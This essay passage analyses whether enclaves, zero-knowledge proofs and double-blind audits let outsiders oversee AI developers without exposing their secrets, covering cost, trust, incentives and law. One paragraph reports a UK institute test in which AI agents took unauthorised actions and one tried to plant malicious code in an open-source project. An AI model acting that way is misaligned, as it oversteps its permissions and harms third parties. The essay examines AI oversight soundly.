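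Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technology. They describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could use the methods that rely on people with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. These methods might also all fail if a government employed only loyal staff on a secret project.

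States will probably be able to evade the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. One unsolved problem is how to confirm, from intercepted data, that a group of chips ran only the work the state declared. Another is how to build small computing clusters for the confidential checks that both sides can physically secure. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but their working paper relies on published research and 18 interviews, and many of the devices don't yet exist.

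In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company under audit. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, even for private companies, and a rival state would have far greater means to deceive. Brundage also co-wrote the reports by Harack and Baker, so agreement among the three reports is not independent confirmation.

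*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to oversee models in use. Fifteen are based on technology that is already commercial, but Ansari rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that controls the deployment. These are largely one researcher's judgements, although a second rater checked seven of them and mostly agreed.

Ansari also questions thresholds based on training computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it used much more computation when answering. B could then deploy such a model without a joint test and still comply with the agreement. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose.

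According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board discusses how to verify a model's training, abilities and safety tests without undermining confidentiality. On physical inspections, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the nuclear inspectors' methods could be used for AI.

Even a perfect system would only help states that wanted an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must first be seriously open to a deal, and that holding out for the best possible terms can prevent one. Coe and Vaynman's model largely leaves out this problem, because it predicts an agreement whenever one would leave both sides better off and neither would gain by breaking it. Vaynman's later work gives more weight to politics. New Books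 Network's page on her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, says that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. If such openings are brief, states that wait for one before starting five years of technical work may miss it.

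## Objections about cost, trust and power

Companies face fewer obstacles than rival states because they can sign enforceable contracts and rent machines from outsiders. Critics can still object that these audits take too much staff time, require trusting someone, give developers little reason to take part, and let participating developers shape the questions.

### Staff time

Trask, Messing and colleagues say the main bottleneck in a double-blind evaluation is now the human work of drafting legal agreements and reviewing code. If so, faster chips will help little. Some outside evaluators get less than a week with a model before its release, and negotiations could easily use up that time before testing begins.

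The pilot's participants describe the work but don't say how many hours it took. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff, so the pilot took time from at least those three groups.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* reports more favourably on an earlier audit with Dailymotion, where the arrangement made extensive legal review unnecessary and was far less of a burden on both the company and the researchers.

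The two accounts are compatible because they compare structured transparency with different alternatives. Dailymotion would otherwise have had to hand over its records, which would have required a careful contract. Google could have let the evaluator send its prompts through an API, which requires little more than an account and a promise not to log the prompts. Structured transparency therefore takes less work than handing over data but more than using an API.

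Standard software would reduce some of this work. Once both sides have approved a test program, they can reuse it with new prompts, because the program's hash stays the same. Trask, Messing and colleagues also note that a developer whose model has a standard interface can name the interface instead of building a mock model. But a new kind of question needs new code, so these measures would mostly help with fixed tests.

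Standard contracts could save even more. Suppose each of ten developers wants to work with each of ten evaluators, and each agreement takes 300 staff hours. Separate contracts for all 100 pairs would take 30,000 hours. If each of the 20 organisations instead spent 300 hours reviewing one common contract, the total would be 6,000 hours.

No such standard exists yet. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They write that decisions about access remain ad hoc and that companies and governments use different terms for the same levels of access.

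Judging by their recommended safeguards, a good deal of work would probably remain even with a standard. They list controls against seven risks, including model theft and stolen passwords, but include secure enclaves for only two. For all seven, they also recommend procedures and contract terms, such as vetting evaluators, reviewing logs and closing accounts when the work ends. Software can help with these tasks, but people still have to judge whether an evaluator is trustworthy.

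### Where the trust goes

An enclave moves much of an evaluator's trust from the developer to the chip's manufacturer, the cloud company and the people who write and check the software. Trask, Messing and colleagues accept that it isn't a "trustless system", because the manufacturer and the cloud company could collude.

Even if the cloud company and the manufacturer don't collude, a flaw in any one layer of the enclave's software can be enough to defeat the protection. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the cloud company is dishonest and an independent 1% chance that the manufacturer would help it. The chance of collusion is then 0.05%. If the enclave runs five layers of software, each with an independent 3% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use, the chance of at least one such flaw is 14%.

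Meta built a system for WhatsApp to summarise users' messages without letting Meta read them. It uses enclave technology from AMD and NVIDIA, as the 2024 rehearsal did. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports finding 28 issues in the system. Eight were serious enough to let attackers get round the privacy protections.

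Trail of Bits also describes how the problems were fixed, so the episode partly supports using enclaves that outsiders have examined thoroughly. But Meta was building a service for a huge number of users. Two organisations preparing a single audit are less likely to pay for such a review, and without one they might never learn about similar flaws in their own system.

The hardware is also open to attack. In 2025, academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to interfere with the traffic between its processor and memory, and in some cases extract the keys that sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist this kind of physical attack. That answer is reasonable for a customer whose cloud provider keeps strangers away from the servers, but much less reassuring to an evaluator when the company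 under audit owns the building they are in.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues argue that past flaws helped enclaves mature and increased public trust in them. This is plausible for flaws that manufacturers fixed, but a weakness that a manufacturer considers outside its responsibilities may remain for years.

Few people can read an attestation report, so most will have to trust somebody else's reading of it. Participants in the 2024 rehearsal wanted a lock icon, which could fail as the one in web browsers has. Browsers rely on a list of companies that vouch for websites, and in 2011 intruders broke into one of these companies, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, and issued false certificates. Somebody used the certificates to intercept the Google traffic of people in Iran while their browsers reported a secure connection.

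Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates and later pushed the companies that issue certificates to record new ones in public logs, where outsiders can spot false ones. An icon for AI audits would need similar logs. Without them, an icon meant to save staff time would leave fewer people looking for mistakes.

The best reply to the objection is that moving trust to somebody with less reason to abuse it can be worthwhile. In the audit of the 2% claim, the developer would benefit from seeing the prompts, while a chip manufacturer would gain little from stealing them and could lose customers if anyone found out. Moving trust helps less when one company has several roles, as Google did in the pilot. Google also designs its own AI chips. If it ran a future test on them, it would be the developer, the cloud company and the chip designer, and the argument about collusion would no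 longer apply.

### Why a developer would agree

Trask and colleagues say in the founding paper that people who hold sensitive data usually have little incentive to let others use it. Better tools make granting access less risky, but not necessarily worthwhile.

Suppose a developer values a public pass at 10 and expects a public fail to cost it 40. Under ordinary access, it also expects to lose 5 through leaked secrets. If *p* is its chance of passing, it will volunteer only if

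10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) − 5 ≥ 0

which means *p* must be at least 90%. If structured transparency prevents the leak, the threshold falls to 80%. If customers or regulators also penalise a refusal by 15, it falls to 50%. In this invented example, the penalty makes more difference than the technology, and the developers least likely to volunteer are still those whose models most need testing.

A developer that could keep a bad result private would have much less to fear. But then outsiders would hear mainly about passes, and they couldn't tell whether a developer that reported nothing had failed the test or never taken it.

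Developers might also agree to audits because they learn something useful from them. Apollo Research doubts that this incentive will be enough for the reviews of training it proposes. According to MINT Research's summary of Apollo's argument, a developer's own engineers are best placed to fix the failures the developer already cares about, while outsiders are needed for the cases the developer has least reason to examine.

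Even experienced evaluators can lose access to models. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Yet Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

eWeek also describes an earlier test in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. Anthropic later paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls. A developer with this kind of concern is worried about what its model might do during a test, and hiding the weights and prompts wouldn't address that.

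### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The Act doesn't give the same right to a university or nonprofit that wants to test the model.

Independent evaluators have to rely on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which binds only the companies that sign it. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories promise access that includes, where appropriate, the model's internal parts and versions without safeguards. But the code doesn't define appropriate access. A developer could argue that access through an enclave is appropriate, and an evaluator could reply that it needs to explore the model freely. The code permits double-blind methods but doesn't require them or specify when they are enough.

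From 2028, the US state of Illinois will require the largest AI developers to commission a compliance audit every year, which will make it harder for them to refuse outside scrutiny altogether. But an auditor can check much of a company's compliance by reading documents and interviewing staff, without a secret benchmark or an enclave. The law may therefore lead to few double-blind tests.

Structured transparency could still change what counts as a good reason for refusing access. Besides the familiar worries about secrets and security, a 2025 UK government paper cited by Hurel and colleagues mentions that developers have no established way to grant access. The tools address those worries directly, and common standards would help establish a procedure.

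Trask and colleagues expect that companies will find it harder to claim they need a copy of people's data once they can provide the same service without one. Likewise, a developer will find it harder to claim that no outsider can test its model without endangering the weights. But this puts pressure on a developer only if somebody can demand an explanation. A law could require developers to accept a double-blind test or state publicly why they can't. A developer with a genuine technical problem could explain it, and regulators could see which excuses kept recurring.

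### Who chooses the questions

Trask and colleagues concede that their tools are "morally agnostic" and warn that some privacy technologies could reduce accountability. For example, an enclave that erases its contents after a test protects both sides' secrets, but it may also erase records that an investigator would need if someone later suspected fraud.

The proposals by Hurel and colleagues show how easily the developer can end up in control. They make the developer responsible for the technical controls on all seven risks in their list of safeguards. The evaluator shares responsibility for the contracts and most of the procedures. Evaluators would have to tell the developer about certain dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. The scheme has no separate category for the risk that a developer might train on the evaluator's prompts, although Bucknall and colleagues consider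 evaluators' secrets especially poorly protected.

Google supported the project, but the division of responsibilities also has a practical reason, because the developer runs the systems and has the most valuable assets to protect. Still, whoever builds the testing environment decides what it can do. If it accepts only single prompts, an evaluator can't study long conversations, even if nobody rejects a particular question.

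Governments can also design an information flow that leaves the public out. In August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing of advanced AI models. Londoño (2026) criticises the decision in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He says outsiders won't know which companies the framework covers, what criteria it uses, who carries out the tests or what the results are. Any approval or refusal could therefore look like political favouritism.

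Londoño accepts that some details must stay secret because attackers could use them, but argues that the government could withhold those and still publish its definitions and criteria. This distinction is also useful for double-blind audits. In the worked example, the evaluator has to hide its 1,000 prompts, but it doesn't have to hide the subjects they cover, the scoring rule or the names of the people who approved the test.

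### When a true result misleads

An accurate audit can still make a product seem safer than it is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in each of five areas, such as cybersecurity or advice to children. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one is 41%. A perfect audit that clears one area reduces this only to 34%, but a customer who reads "independently tested" may imagine a much bigger improvement.

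The audit is worth even less if the developer picks the area. Suppose the developer chooses one where it knows the chance of a flaw is only 1%. The overall risk before the audit is then 35%, and a pass reduces it by less than one percentage point, even though the enclave works equally well in both cases.

Developers can also try many versions of a model and publicise the best score. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite research on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The research found that one developer tested 27 private versions before publishing the top scorer. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta.

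The same approach would undermine the 2% test. Suppose 27 versions each have a true failure rate of 2.5%, and the developer tests each one on a fresh random sample of 1,000 prompts. A single version has about a 13% chance of producing 19 or fewer harmful replies, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is about 98%. An enclave could accurately certify that version's score, and the certificate would still mislead anyone who didn't know about the other 26. A useful certificate would have to state how many related versions the developer had tested.

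Publicizing an evaluation can improve a model's reputation even if the results stay private. In announcing the Gemini pilot, Isaac and colleagues say that double-blind evaluations remove the trade-off between exposing a model and exposing a test. They hope the pilot will help the industry build safer and more widely trusted systems. A reader could easily take the announcement as evidence that Gemini had done well, although nobody published a score.

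### Companies that already hold the data

Some critics think privacy technology can strengthen large companies even when it protects people's information. In 2020, Apple and Google built a contact-tracing system into their phones that stored records of people's encounters on the phones themselves. Britain and France wanted apps that collected more information centrally, but those apps worked poorly on iPhones without Apple's help, and Britain abandoned its design. Michael Veale, a legal scholar who had helped to develop a similar privacy-protecting protocol, argued that the problem with the companies' system was the power they gained by controlling the software on billions of phones, not privacy.

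AI audits could create a similar dependence. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models and rent out cloud computers. If regulators made enclaves the standard way to test models, these companies could run much of the equipment used to inspect themselves and their competitors. OpenMined lists Google, Microsoft, Twitter/X and Meta among PySyft's early funders. More recently, it has had several years of support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation. This funding gives regulators a good reason to have the software checked independently, though it doesn't show that the funders control the software.

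Double-blind tests in an enclave could also reduce the pressure on developers to publish their models' weights, by making closed models seem as easy to check as open ones. Outsiders would still be able to run only the tests the developers approve.

However, developers of the most advanced closed models were already unlikely to hand over their weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator such a model's readable weights so that the evaluator could keep a benchmark secret. For most evaluators, the realistic alternative to an enclave is an API that exposes their prompts to the developer. An enclave protects them better, even if the developer keeps most of the power.

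Funding can also affect who audits a developer. According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested that the industry pool its funding for audits, or that developers pay for audits without choosing the auditors. He pointed to financial auditing as a warning of what happens when auditors come to depend on the companies they examine. Developers could likewise be kept from choosing the questions. A developer could object that a test would expose a particular secret, but an independent arbiter would decide whether the objection was genuine. The developer couldn't reject a question merely because it expected a bad answer.

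## Whether the trade-off between oversight and secrecy disappears

Supporters of structured transparency make two different claims about it. The strong claim is that secrecy no longer justifies refusing oversight. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, OpenMined's entry on the UK government's website, says the work with Dailymotion and LinkedIn showed that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". The weak claim is that outsiders can now learn more for the same amount of disclosure. Trask and colleagues are closer to this view in the founding paper, where they call the methods "not complete solutions" but an opportunity to expand the Pareto frontier.

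### Moving the frontier or reaching the corner

A Pareto frontier is the set of arrangements that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. This one can be drawn on a chart with the developer's disclosure along the bottom and the amount of oversight up the side, each scored from 0 to 10. The table gives invented scores for the best oversight available at each level of disclosure.

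| Disclosure | Oversight with older methods | Oversight if the weak claim is true | Oversight if the strong claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the weak claim is true, a developer that used to disclose 5 can keep disclosing 5, which raises oversight from 6 to 8, or cut its disclosure to 2, which leaves oversight at 6. The weak claim can therefore be true even if oversight doesn't improve.

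Zero-knowledge proofs could even make oversight worse. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, are enthusiastic about the technology but point out that redacting documents by hand is tedious, which encourages people to disclose more than they have to. If proofs became easy to produce, people might withhold relevant information that they would otherwise have been willing to share.

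*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* takes a position between the two claims, that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. A developer at zero on the chart would have to move from there, but it could still object to particular requests. This position is much easier to defend than the strong claim.

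OpenMined bases the strong claim on the Christchurch Call pilot, although according to the same entry, PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. A pilot like this can show that some questions can be answered while keeping secrets, but the strong claim is about oversight in general, so it needs an argument as well as an example.

### The argument for the strong claim

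OpenMined doesn't set out a full argument, but the strong claim needs something like this:

1. Oversight needs answers, not copies.
2. Any agreed function of secret inputs can be computed without revealing them.
3. The answers give away nothing worth protecting.
4. The right questions can be stated in advance.
5. The inputs can be shown to be genuine.
6. Therefore secrecy is no ground for refusing oversight.

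Evaluators can state their questions in advance for a fixed test, but not for an open-ended investigation. Commitments can authenticate the files a developer supplies, but they can't reveal the ones it leaves out. The claim about agreed functions rests on a theorem. The remaining claims are that oversight needs only answers and that those answers are harmless. The first depends on what oversight is for, and the second depends on which secrets deserve protection.

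### What the theorem guarantees

Andrew Yao, and then Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, established the central results on secure computation in the 1980s. Suppose *n* parties hold secret inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and agree on a function *f* that a computer could evaluate efficiently if it had all the inputs. The parties can compute *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) using a protocol that is as safe as giving the inputs to an incorruptible helper who computes *f*, hands out the agreed results and reveals nothing else.

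Cryptographers make "as safe as" precise by comparing two worlds. In the real world, an attacker *A* controls some of the parties while they run the protocol π. In the ideal world, an attacker *S* controls the same parties, but everyone sends their inputs to the helper. The protocol is secure if, for every *A*, there is an *S* such that

REAL(π, *A*) ≈ IDEAL(*f*, *S*)

Each side of the formula represents everything the attacker learns together with everything the honest parties receive, and ≈ means that no efficient test can distinguish the two sides. The attacker can therefore do no harm in the protocol that it couldn't also do with the helper.

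The exact guarantee depends on how many parties are dishonest.

| Dishonest parties | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | Secrecy, a correct result, and delivery of that result to the honest parties | Messages arrive on time, and nobody can forge the sender |
| Fewer than half | The same | Also a broadcast channel, so that everyone receives the same announcement |
| Half or more | Secrecy and a correct result, but a dishonest party can stop the run | Also that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the attacker to solve |

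An audit between one developer and one evaluator belongs in the bottom row, because if either one is dishonest, half the parties are dishonest. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will get a result.

A protocol that is secure by itself may fail when it runs at the same time as others, and preventing this takes a stronger design with extra assumptions about how the parties set it up. The theorem shows only that a protocol exists, and the known protocols could take months or years to run for a large language model.

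The theorem doesn't cover substituted models or revealing results, because even a perfectly honest helper couldn't protect against them. A protocol that imitates the helper can't resolve a conflict between oversight and secrecy that the helper couldn't resolve.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

In March 2026, Google's quantum computing researchers estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush et al., 2026) that a quantum computer with fewer than 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum information) could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies in minutes. Such computers don't exist yet. Other people needed to check the result, but thieves might misuse it. Researchers would usually support such an estimate by publishing the circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would perform. The Google team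 instead published a zero-knowledge proof that they had circuits of the stated size. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, this lets outsiders verify the claims without learning sensitive details of the attack.

When a member of a cryptography mailing list asked about independent review, Ivezic (2026) replied in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* that a proof is arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. He was right in principle, because a reviewer can miss an error that a sound proof system would reject.

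Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits released its own proof, which beat Google's on every measure (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). The firm did this by exploiting several flaws in Google's code for producing proofs, not by making a quantum breakthrough. Google fixed the code, and the episode doesn't cast doubt on its scientific claims. But because the circuits were hidden, readers had to rely on the code instead of counting the operations directly.

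Google's circuits didn't stay secret for long. In June, *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported that reproducing them had taken two months. Google's figures may have helped other researchers by showing what was achievable, although they might have succeeded anyway.

An AI evaluator could face a similar problem if it found a prompt that made a model explain how to build a weapon. It could prove to the public that it had such a prompt without revealing it, but even the announcement might help attackers. Suppose an attacker would have to spend $100,000 to search for the prompt, would value it at $500,000, and would certainly find it if it existed. If the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that it exists, the search has an expected value of $50,000, which is less than it costs. The evaluator's announcement reveals only one bit of information,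 but it raises the expected value to $500,000 and makes the search worthwhile.

An incorruptible helper would have the same difficulty, because the answer itself is dangerous, however it is computed. The developer also has to see the wording to fix the weakness. The proof therefore reduces the conflict with the public, perhaps only for a few months, and moves the rest to the developer and any government laboratory that receives the details. Defenders can reasonably say that this is better than publishing everything or asking people to take the evaluator's word. That supports the weak claim, but the answer is still dangerous to whoever it could be used against.

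### Results that depend on a hidden method

Some answers are accurate but hard to interpret without information that the developer keeps secret. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. The drawing looks impressive, but the training data may have contained many similar ones. Outsiders can't see that data, so they can't tell whether the drawing is evidence of reasoning or of memory.

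A defender of the strong claim could reply that the evaluator only needs another answer, which a private search could provide by counting the similar drawings in the training data without revealing the data. This works if the evaluator thinks to ask and both sides can define "similar" precisely enough for a program. Bucknall and colleagues think that checking a dataset for a particular item could help find copyright violations, but would probably not be enough for an evaluator exploring the data for harmful content.

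The same problem arises in criminal trials, where more is at stake. Police sometimes collect evidence with software that they keep secret so that criminals can't learn to evade it, but defendants have a right to inspect and challenge the evidence against them. In *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights*, Bitan, Canetti and colleagues (2022) built a prototype that supports claims about the software while keeping it hidden. They also consider how the method's existence might affect cases that don't use it. For example, a judge could ask why the police had claimed secrecy without offering a proof.

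A talk abstract from Aarhus University, apparently by Canetti, makes a legal version of the strong claim. It says that the law currently tries to balance the harms to each side because it assumes that it can't honour everyone's rights, but that cryptography makes it possible to honour them all.

Whether the trade-off disappears depends on what a criminal defendant has a right to. Suppose the police prove, without disclosing their program's code, that the program received an illegal file from the defendant's internet address. If the defendant has a right to know whether that happened, the proof may be better than an officer's testimony. But internet providers often reassign addresses, and an expert who read the code might notice that the program recorded the wrong time and that the address belonged to somebody else when the file was sent. If the defendant has a right to look for mistakes the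 police didn't anticipate, a proof of the claims the police chose doesn't satisfy that right.

Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that if the agreed procedure is flawed and produces an unexpected result, relying on a proof may make the mistake harder to identify and correct. They suggest designing procedures that raise an alert when something unexpected happens and let the parties revisit what they agreed. This would help if a program behaved strangely, but not if it recorded the wrong time without any sign of error.

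Publishing the software wouldn't necessarily help the defendant either. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) discusses the criticism, known as "seeing without knowing", that people who receive information they can't understand may gain only a false sense of power. A jury would learn little from thousands of lines of code, so the defendant needs an expert who can read it.

A human expert could notice errors that nobody has thought of, while the theorem's imaginary helper only computes what the parties have agreed. Proofs can remove the conflict between oversight and secrecy for claims that both sides know they want to check. For unforeseen errors, the conflict remains, because the expert has to see the software and the police have to trust the expert with it.

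### Verdicts without reasons

The US tax agency, the IRS, uses algorithms to help decide whom to audit. It has good reason to keep them secret, because people who knew the rules could arrange their tax returns to avoid an audit. But taxpayers may suspect that the algorithms are biased. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that a review board could publish a process for certifying them. The board might restrict the keywords an algorithm could use, for example, or test it for bias on a set of sample cases. Each audit would come with a zero-knowledge proof that a certified algorithm had selected the taxpayer, while the algorithm and the data stayed hidden.

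They suggest something similar for the stress tests that the Federal Reserve uses to check whether banks could survive a crisis. The Federal Reserve would give each bank a proof that the secret test had passed a public certification process.

Under the IRS proposal, a taxpayer would learn that an approved algorithm had selected her, but not why. If she suspected that it singled out people who had recently changed jobs, and the board had tested only for political bias, the proof wouldn't help her. She could still read the certification rules and argue publicly that they were too narrow.

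*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to hold government agencies to rules that may be classified. Such a proof could show that an agency had obeyed its rules, which would be useful to a court that had already read them. But if the rules were secret, the public still couldn't tell whether they were acceptable. These proofs are therefore much more useful to outsiders when the rules are public.

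AI auditors also have to decide how much of their reasoning to publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details of AI systems should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes expert judgement. They would let auditors publish a summarised or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. This moves the conflict, because the company can give the auditor the information it needs, but the public has to trust the auditor's reading of it.

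Brundage and colleagues recognise that people will want to know whether the auditors are any good. They propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. This would give the public some protection against careless auditors, but people would have to trust the nonprofit too.

Defenders can point out that people often rely on expert verdicts. Investors, for example, rarely see a company's confidential accounts, but they use the auditor's opinion. The comparison is fair if the published report explains what the auditor examined and how confident it is, since a report that gave only "pass" would give readers much less information. Brundage and colleagues want every report to cover its scope, its level of assurance and the reasoning behind its conclusions.

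Separate totals for each type of harm would also give the public some of the reasons. A school considering buying the model in the worked example could see how many of the 17 harmful replies were about self-harm, but it couldn't judge whether the evaluator had classified a borderline reply correctly without reading it.

### Secrets that hide wrongdoing

A developer may keep its training data secret because it obtained some of the data improperly. Bucknall and colleagues list defending against copyright liability and hiding the mishandling of data among the possible motives for secrecy. Such a developer objects to outsiders learning the truth about its data by any method, including one that doesn't give them a copy.

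The developer has a reason to keep the answer secret, but the public has no reason to protect it. The strong claim is therefore right that this kind of secrecy is not a legitimate ground for refusal, but it never was one. Structured transparency makes a difference because the same files may also contain legitimate secrets, which the developer could previously use as an excuse to refuse.

Bamberger and colleagues describe a procedure for lawsuits over stolen customer lists that could allow oversight without disclosure. Each company commits to its own list, and the companies then jointly prove how many entries the lists share. Neither company has to show its list to the other or to the court. A publisher and an AI developer could use the same method to count how many of the publisher's books were in the training data. If the developer had committed to its complete data, a result of 400 books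 out of 1,000 would be strong evidence of copying and would reveal little else. A developer that refused to take part would need a reason other than protecting trade secrets.

Exact copies are easy to count. If the developer had stored the books in a different format or used only extracts, the parties would first have to agree on what counts as a match. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that an expert could write a program to measure similarity without seeing either side's files. A poor definition of a match could still miss most of the copying, perhaps without either side noticing.

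They also limit their proposal for government algorithms to cases where there is a legitimate reason for secrecy. They think there was no such reason to keep FST secret, a program that New York City's crime laboratory used to analyse DNA evidence. In a case like that, a proof would only protect a secret that the government should have disclosed. Cryptography can't determine whether a secret deserves protection, so somebody has to decide that before choosing a tool to protect it.

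Limiting an evaluator to a narrow question may also hide wrongdoing that nobody suspects. An evaluator who reads a developer's training data to look for leaked test questions might come across thousands of stolen medical records. A private search would return only a count of the leaked questions, and the evaluator would never see the records. A developer with something serious to hide might therefore welcome a double-blind test on another subject. Bamberger and colleagues accept that limited disclosure could impede audits and prevent unexpected discoveries.

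They raise a related concern about trade secret law, which deliberately leaves some gaps in protection. For example, it generally lets employees take their skills and experience to a new job, even if they gained them while working with confidential information. A company that used cryptography to limit what its employees saw could keep more secret than the law would otherwise allow, and lawmakers might never have agreed to that if asked.

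The tools reduce the conflict between oversight and secrecy when outsiders already suspect a particular wrong and can turn their suspicion into a precise question. When nobody suspects anything, the tools may make a wrong harder to discover than an ordinary inspection would.

Even a precise question is of little use if the developer can reject it, as model owners could in OpenMined's early deployments. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* suggests that legislation could require developers to cooperate with important research. Its example is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed American law under which the National Science Foundation would vet research projects and social media companies would have to provide the information those projects needed. A similar law for AI could let developers insist on a private computation instead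 of handing over copies.
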